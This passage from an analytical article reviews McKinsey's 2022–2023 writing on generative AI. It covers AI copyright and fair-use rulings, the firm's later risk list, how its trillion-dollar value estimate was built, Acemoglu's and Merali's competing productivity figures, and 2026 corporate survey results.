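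Companies generally pay for long instructions with each request, and about one respondent in five told Tinkoff and colleagues that operating costs had limited their organization's use of AI. A model also won't always follow the instructions. Deciding what the norms are may be harder. If a policy tells a chatbot to be generous to loyal customers and also to treat all customers alike, its answers will be inconsistent, and better technology won't settle which rule the company meant.

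### Who owns the output

The fifth warning, on intellectual property, includes two questions, one of which is who can claim a product design or idea that a model produces from a user's prompt.

US law is now fairly clear on whether generated work can be copyrighted. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that copyright protects only human authorship. It also concluded that with current tools a prompt alone isn't enough, because the user doesn't control how the model turns it into a picture or text. People can still hold copyright in their own material that remains visible in the output, in creative changes they make to the output, and in an original arrangement of generated pieces. In March 2025 a federal appeals court, in Thaler v. Perlmutter, upheld the Office's refusal to register a picture whose only listed author was a machine.

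If a designer types one prompt and the company prints the result on its packaging, a competitor may be free to copy the picture, unless trademark law or something else protects it. OpenAI's terms of use assign its rights in the output to the user, but those terms can't create a copyright that the law doesn't recognize.

McKinsey also asked about ideas, which copyright has never covered. A patent can protect an invention, but another federal appeals court ruled in August 2022 that only a human can be named as the inventor. That ruling answered part of the question four months before the article called it "up for debate".

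### Copying from training data

McKinsey also asked what happens when a model plagiarizes a source it was trained on. The main American cases concern an earlier step, when developers copy works to train the model. These cases depend on fair use, a rule that allows some copying without permission, based partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original.

Two federal judges in California ruled for AI companies in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup held that training a model on books was fair use but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 per book, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026. In Kadrey v. Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought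 training on protected works without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, because a model can flood the market with competing works.

The first US appeals court to consider whether AI training can be fair use ruled against ROSS Intelligence, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. The start-up had built a search engine for legal questions. Its contractor wrote about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages from court rulings, labeled by how well they answered it. The drafters based questions on thousands of headnotes, short summaries of legal points written by the editors of Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal database. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held that this was not fair use because ROSS used the headnotes for a very similar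 purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw. She also noted that ROSS's tool was not generative. It only returned passages from existing rulings, so the decision leaves open whether training chatbots can be fair use.

The case was closer than that summary suggests. Judge Stephanos Bibas, who decided it in the federal district court in Delaware, had declined in 2023 to rule on fair use before a trial. He changed his mind in 2025, writing that "Wisdom does not always find me". In *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), Authors Alliance argues that the appeals court got "merger" wrong. Under that doctrine, copyright doesn't protect the wording of an idea that people can express in only a few ways. The objection has some force because, under Westlaw's guidelines, editors should generally follow the court's own language.

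ROSS looks more like McKinsey's typical reader than OpenAI does because it was a small company that trained a specialized tool on material from its own industry. Executives who respond to the fourth warning by training a model on trade publications or a competitor's manuals should first ask a lawyer about ROSS.

None of these rulings settles what happens when a model's output copies a source. The writers who sued Anthropic didn't claim that its chatbot had given users copies of their books. A Munich court addressed the question in November 2025, when it held OpenAI liable over song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced. Several large vendors promise to defend business customers against copyright claims over output, usually on conditions such as leaving the vendor's filters on. For a company that only uses a chatbot, the terms of that promise probably matter more than the training cases.

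### What McKinsey added six months later

McKinsey's June 2023 report, *The economic potential of generative AI*, lists eight risks in its Box 5. Three of them, fairness, intellectual property and reliability, were largely on the December list already. The other five were new:

- privacy, for example when information that a user types in later appears in a model's output
- security, including faster cyberattacks and prompt injection, in which an outsider's instructions trick a model into doing something its user didn't intend
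- explainability, since nobody can fully trace how billions of numbers lead to a given answer
- effects on the workforce, which might fall harder on some groups and places
- social and environmental costs, such as carbon emissions from training.

The warning about company norms disappeared, and inappropriate content no longer had an entry of its own.

The December article's most serious omissions were security and privacy. A company could already leak a client's secrets by letting staff paste them into ChatGPT. Prompt injection mattered less while a chatbot could only write text for a person to read, but an attacker can do much more through an agent that reads incoming email and can send it.

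### The harms companies report

McKinsey's surveys give some idea of which warnings have come true. In *The state of AI in 2025* (2025), 51% of respondents whose organizations used AI reported at least one negative consequence. Nearly a third reported harm from inaccuracy, the first warning on the December 2022 list. Problems with explainability, which wasn't on that list, were the second most common. The companies that gained most from AI were more likely than others to report harm, particularly over intellectual property and regulation, but they also had twice as many AI uses in operation and so more chances for something to go wrong.

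The 2026 edition reports which risks companies were trying to reduce, not which harms they had suffered. A separate survey, McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), covered about 500 organizations between December 2025 and January 2026. Of its respondents, 74% called inaccuracy a highly relevant risk and 72% said the same of cybersecurity. The gap between how many companies considered a risk relevant and how many were working on it was especially wide for intellectual property and privacy.

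Only about 8% of organizations in the trust survey reported an AI-related incident, although 51% had reported a negative consequence in the annual survey a few months earlier. The wording probably explains much of the difference. A wrong figure caught before a meeting could count as a negative consequence, but few companies would log it as an incident. The trust survey also questioned people responsible for, or expert in, AI governance, risk or investment, while the annual survey reached staff at all levels. Both figures depend on what companies notice, so a company that never checks its chatbot's answers will report few errors.

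### The advice

McKinsey advised executives to find the parts of their business where generative AI could have the most immediate effect and to set up a way of monitoring the technology as it changed. It called one step a "no-regrets move": assembling a team of data scientists, lawyers and business managers to work through five questions. In substance, they were:

1. Where could the technology help or disrupt our industry and our own business?
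2. Should we wait and watch, pay for trials or build a new business, and should the answer differ between departments?
3. Given the models' limitations, how will we choose which uses to pursue?
4. How will we find the right partners, communities and platforms?
5. What legal and community standards must the models meet to keep people's trust?

"Generative AI Is Here" advises companies to encourage experiments in the meantime, within guardrails (limits on what staff and software may do) and in "sandboxed" environments, where a test can't affect customers or live systems.

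This was reasonable advice for December 2022, because a team and a sandbox cost little and did not commit a company to a technology that was about to change quickly. The third question was the most useful because it made the choice of uses depend on the models' weaknesses. The fourth suits a consulting firm's interests, although a company with no AI specialists did need outside help. Van der Veken, a McKinsey senior partner, comments in the 2026 survey that many leaders had until recently assumed AI was beyond their own technology teams, but now ask what they need to build the tools themselves.

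The advice didn't say who should be in charge. In the trust survey, organizations that gave a specific group, such as an AI governance or internal audit team, clear responsibility for the safe use of AI averaged 2.6 on McKinsey's four-level scale of good practice, compared with 1.8 for those with no accountable function. This is weak evidence that clear ownership improves practice, because well-run companies tend to have both, and the scale doesn't measure whether the practices prevented harm. Still, a committee of lawyers, engineers and managers can discuss all five questions without anyone having the authority to stop a bad project. The advice didn't mention training staff either, though nearly 60% of the survey's respondents named gaps in knowledge and training as the main obstacle to responsible practice.

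More seriously, none of the five questions covers who will check the output, although the article's first warning was that it could be wrong. In the 2025 survey, one of the practices that most distinguished the companies gaining most from AI was having a defined process for deciding when a person must validate a model's output. An executive in 2022 could have added a sixth question about who would do the checking, and set aside time for it.

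## How the list of uses became an estimate in trillions of dollars

Six months after the article, McKinsey estimated that generative AI could add $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy. In between, the firm published a guide for chief executives. Chui, Roberts and Yee co-wrote all three.

The guide, *What every CEO should know about generative AI*, came out in May 2023. The December article had given each use a phrase or two, but the guide worked through four examples and explained what a company would have to buy or build. A software team could subscribe to a code-completion tool. A bank could connect an existing model to software that read annual reports and earnings calls for its relationship managers. A company with a support desk could train a model further on its best support chats. A drug company had decided to train a model from scratch on microscope images. The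 guide treated customer support as a separate use, though the article had mentioned it only as an example of interaction work. The guide didn't estimate what these uses were worth to the economy.

McKinsey's *The economic potential of generative AI*, published the following June, attached dollar values to 63 use cases in 16 business functions. It defined a use case as an application of the technology to a particular business problem, with at least one measurable outcome. Personalized marketing, which the December article had described as something the software could write, now had outcomes that a company could measure, namely the cost of writing personalized emails and the revenue they brought in.

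About 75% of the value fell in four areas: customer operations, marketing and sales, software engineering, and research and development. All but customer operations had been on the December list. Risk and legal work had its own entry in December but was not among the four. Manufacturing and supply chains had been prominent in McKinsey's earlier estimates for AI in general, but generative AI was worth much less there because the big gains had come from numerical prediction and optimization.

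McKinsey also kept the article's emphasis on language and knowledge work and added numbers. It estimated that existing technology could in theory automate 60% to 70% of working hours, up from about 50% in its 2017 analysis. For managing people and developing talent, the figure rose from 16% to 49%. These percentages cover all technology, including older kinds, and measure hours rather than jobs.

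The report started from McKinsey's existing database of AI uses, and its endnotes don't cite the December article. The article and the report share authors and much of their content, but there is no sign that anyone estimated the dollar value of the article's five entries. Endnote 19 states that humans did all the report's research, analysis and writing, whereas the December article had ChatGPT as a guest author.

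### Pricing a use case

The report's appendix explains how McKinsey valued the use cases. For each use in each industry, it multiplied four numbers:

value = industry revenue × the function's cost as a share of revenue × the share of that cost AI can affect × the expected gain

Suppose a hypothetical industry earns $1,000 billion a year and spends 5% of it, or $50 billion, on customer service. If AI can affect 75% of that spending and the expected gain on the affected part is 40%, this use is worth $15 billion a year. Adding up the results for every use and industry gives the total.

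Companies' accounts can supply the first two numbers. The last two are largely judgments, for which McKinsey drew on more than 100 experts, and errors in one multiply errors in the other. If AI can affect only 50% of the spending and the gain is 20%, the estimate for the invented industry falls from $15 billion to $5 billion, although neither change looks drastic by itself.

McKinsey's judgments went well beyond the measurements in customer operations, where it put the potential gain at 30% to 45% of the function's cost. It cited an early version of the support-worker study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which had found a 14% rise in problems solved per hour, equivalent to about 12% less labor per problem. McKinsey also expected software to handle many inquiries on its own, which could justify a higher figure, but the study didn't test that.

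The total is a value potential, meaning the yearly gain if the whole economy adopted these uses, with no date for when that would happen. McKinsey based it on the 2022 economy and left out any new products or services that generative AI might make possible. That makes the estimate cautious in one respect, but it is also generous because it doesn't subtract the cost of the software or of reorganizing work around it. The range is about 2.6% to 4.4% of world output in 2022, which was roughly $100 trillion.

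McKinsey also wrote that generative AI would increase the impact of all AI by "15 to 40 percent". It valued other AI and analytics at $11.0 trillion to $17.7 trillion a year. The 15% comes from dividing the low figure for generative AI by the high figure for other AI and analytics (2.6/17.7), and the 40% comes from dividing the high figure by the low one (4.4/11.0). Dividing low by low gives 24%, and high by high gives 25%.

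The wide range makes sense only if one estimate could easily be too high while the other is too low. That seems unlikely, since both depend on the size of the same industries and on similar judgments about what companies can achieve, so "about a quarter" would probably have been a better summary.

### From working hours to economic growth

A list of 63 uses misses many small ones, such as an office worker asking a chatbot to tidy up a memo. McKinsey therefore made a second estimate based on the work people do, dividing some 850 occupations into more than 2,100 activities and modeling when generative AI could perform each of them. Part of the resulting gain was already in the first estimate, since cheaper customer service mostly means less labor per customer. After removing the overlap, McKinsey estimated a combined gain of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion a year.

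Both ends of that range are exactly $3.5 trillion above the corresponding ends of the first. The second method therefore added a single figure, and the width of the range comes entirely from the 63 use cases. This is hard to defend, because predicting how software will affect 2,100 activities is surely no easier than valuing 63 uses.

McKinsey's estimate in trillions of dollars isn't tied to a particular year, but its growth estimates are dated. To make them, McKinsey allowed time for developers to turn a technical ability into a working product, compared the product's cost with wages in each country, and allowed more time for companies to adopt it. Technology of all kinds automates half of the time people spent on their 2023 work activities by 2030 in the fastest scenario and by 2060 in the slowest. McKinsey estimates that generative AI adds 0.1 to 0.6 percentage points a year to growth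 in labor productivity, or output per hour of work, through 2040.

Over the 17 years from 2023, those rates compound to between 1.7% and about 11%. The estimate of $6.1 trillion to $7.9 trillion is roughly 6% to 8% of 2022 world output. So in McKinsey's slow scenario, most of the potential value would still be unrealized in 2040, which is a good reason not to quote the estimate as a forecast.

The growth figures also depend on the assumption that people whose work AI takes over will move to other activities at least as productive as what they did in 2022. Suppose 100 people each produce one unit of output, and AI then lets 90 of them produce all 100 units. If the other ten find work as productive as their old work, total output rises to 110. If their new work is half as productive, it rises to 105. If they find no work, it stays at 100.

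McKinsey stated this condition clearly and called for retraining and other support for workers. But its range doesn't show what happens if the condition fails, and people who lose a well-paid specialized job often end up in a worse one.

### Acemoglu's much lower figure

Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the 2024 Nobel prize, expects much less. His paper *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025) uses a version of Hulten's theorem. If a technology makes some tasks cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is about equal to those tasks' share of the economy times the average saving on them. For example, a 20% saving on tasks that make up 5% of the economy raises productivity by about 1%.

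In his first draft, Acemoglu found a gain in total factor productivity of at most 0.71% over ten years, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He later revised this to 0.66%. Total factor productivity is the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital.

The table shows the steps in his first draft beside those of a reply. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) used the same framework and got a result 28 times as large.

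| Step | Acemoglu, first draft | Merali |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 19.9% |
| Share of those that companies can profitably hand to AI within ten years | 23% | not applied |
| Gain on each task | 27% | 175.1% |
| Labor's share of costs | 57% | 57% |
| Gain in productivity over ten years | 0.71% | about 20% |

Acemoglu's 27% is an average from two experiments, one on professional writing and one on the support workers. He thinks it may be too high for the economy as a whole, because those tasks were easy for AI to learn. A support chat either solves the customer's problem or doesn't, and a model can learn from thousands of examples of each. Many other tasks depend heavily on context and have no agreed measure of success, so a model has less to learn from.

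The 23% figure is the weakest part of the estimate. It comes from a study of computer vision, where a company often has to build and install a system for one particular job, such as checking ingredients in a bakery, but a company can start using a chatbot by buying a subscription. Acemoglu had little other evidence to use in early 2024, but there was never much reason to expect the two technologies to cost the same.

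Merali mainly objects that Acemoglu treats AI's abilities as fixed. In Merali's experiment, over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers did tasks from their professions, such as revising a financial report or evaluating a vendor's contract. He randomly gave each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Each year of progress in the models cut the time people took by about 8%. Merali projected this improvement forward to get the gain of 175.1%.

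The objection is a good one, because models have improved enormously since the experiments Acemoglu used. The 20% figure is much less convincing, because Acemoglu's framework calls for a cost saving, and costs can't fall by 175.1%. If output per hour rises by that much, each task takes about 64% less time. Using 64% in the same calculation gives a gain of about 7%, and restoring the 23% that Merali left out lowers it to 1.7%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how many tasks companies will find worth handing to AI, which an experiment on individual workers can't show.

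The experiment also has some of the features that worry Acemoglu. The tasks took 26 minutes on average, and experts graded the results. Merali found that newer models produced better work on their own, but people using them did not, apparently because they stopped once the result was good enough. Gains were much smaller on tasks that needed several software tools. That finding is probably out of date, because participants had only a basic chatbot and agents have improved a great deal since.

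*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, another reply, starts with the four ways Acemoglu says AI can raise productivity: automating more tasks, helping people with the tasks they keep, improving machines at tasks they already do, and creating new tasks. His headline number covers only the first two. Like McKinsey, he left out new products that might turn out to matter most, though nobody can reliably estimate their effect. Larger gains could also come from research, but *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) cites the economist Charles Jones's work on "weak links", the steps that AI can't speed up and that hold back everything else.

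The gap between Acemoglu's and McKinsey's estimates is smaller than it looks. MIT's Sloan School of Management compared Acemoglu's estimate of a gain close to 1% of US GDP over ten years with a McKinsey estimate of $17.1 trillion to $25.6 trillion a year. The McKinsey range covers the whole world, has no date, and is the sum of its figures for generative AI and all other AI.

Comparing growth rates is fairer. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by a total of 1.1% to 1.6% over ten years, including the effect of extra investment. That is 0.11 to 0.16 percentage points a year, which is near the bottom of McKinsey's range of 0.1 to 0.6 if hours worked stay the same. Acemoglu and McKinsey still disagree about what is likely, but by less than the headlines suggest.

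In issue 50 of *International Productivity Monitor* (2026), Baily, Byrne, Kane and Soto call generative AI's effect on labor productivity uncertain. They distinguish innovations whose effect on growth fades once everyone has adopted them from those that keep raising growth, either by leading to many further innovations or by improving research itself. Baily was an outside adviser on McKinsey's June 2023 report.

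### What companies reported in 2026

McKinsey's annual survey, which Chui still co-authors, provides some of the newest evidence on what companies have gained from AI. Tinkoff and colleagues questioned 1,719 people in 97 countries between May 4 and June 8, 2026, and weighted the answers by each country's contribution to world GDP. The respondents were individuals describing their employers. They were a senior group, with top executives making up 44% of those who answered questions about their own use of AI.

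The share of respondents whose organizations used generative AI rose from 33% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to McKinsey's *AI at work but not at scale*. In 2026, 89% reported regular use of some kind of AI in at least one function. Fewer were scaling AI across the organization, though that share rose from 38% to 44% in a year.

Among people who use AI in their own jobs, 80% said it had made them more productive. But only 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organization's earnings before interest and taxes, and just 6% both attributed at least 5% of those earnings to AI and described its value as significant. Both shares were about the same as a year earlier.

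The 80% is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are poor judges of their own speed. In the 2025 trial in which AI tools slowed experienced developers by 19%, the developers thought the tools had made them faster. Both percentages could also be accurate. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may spend that hour on something that doesn't affect earnings, or the report may wait just as long for a manager's approval.

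The estimate of $2.6 trillion to $4.4 trillion describes an economy in which companies have fully adopted the 63 uses. Most companies in the survey hadn't scaled AI of any kind, so the 37% doesn't test the estimate. The estimate also has no date, so disappointing results in 2026, or even 2036, can't refute it. Without a date, it is much less useful to an executive deciding what to spend next year.

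Earnings are also the wrong measure for this purpose. If every insurer uses AI to process claims more cheaply, competition may force them all to cut prices. Their customers would gain and the economy would be more productive, but the insurers would report no effect on earnings. A company can also use AI to write better advertisements and take customers from a rival, which raises its earnings but may add nothing to the economy.

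The survey covers every kind of AI, which makes its results by function hard to compare with the June 2023 report. Respondents most often reported lower costs in supply chain management, service operations and manufacturing. The result for service operations fits the report's emphasis on customer operations, but McKinsey had expected relatively little from generative AI in the other two. Older forecasting and optimization software may explain much of the reduction in costs. Respondents most often reported higher revenue in marketing and sales, as the report would suggest.

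The survey is more informative about jobs, and therefore about the condition behind McKinsey's growth figures. In 2025, 32% of respondents at organizations using AI expected it to reduce their workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. So far, most of the work hours AI saves have probably stayed inside companies, where managers decide how to use them. Even so, 39% now expect cuts in the coming year. If they are right, the productivity of the jobs people move into will matter much more.

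Costs have also become harder to ignore than they were in the four-number formula. In a comment published with the survey, Chui writes that the price per token (a small piece of text that a model processes) has fallen, but companies' use of tokens has grown faster. Spending by suppliers is rising too. The Next Web's *McKinsey’s new AI report argues the productivity payoff is real but conditional* (2026) reported that capital spending by the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed $650 billion in 2026. It argued that this spending makes sense only if the productivity gains that McKinsey called elusive eventually arrive.

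McKinsey's growth estimate, which has dates attached, will be easier to check than its estimate in trillions of dollars, at least at the upper end. US productivity has grown by about 2% a year on average since 1947, according to MIT. An extra 0.6 percentage points a year would be noticeable if it lasted for most of a decade, although economists would still argue about how much of it came from generative AI. An extra 0.1 points would be almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary variation.
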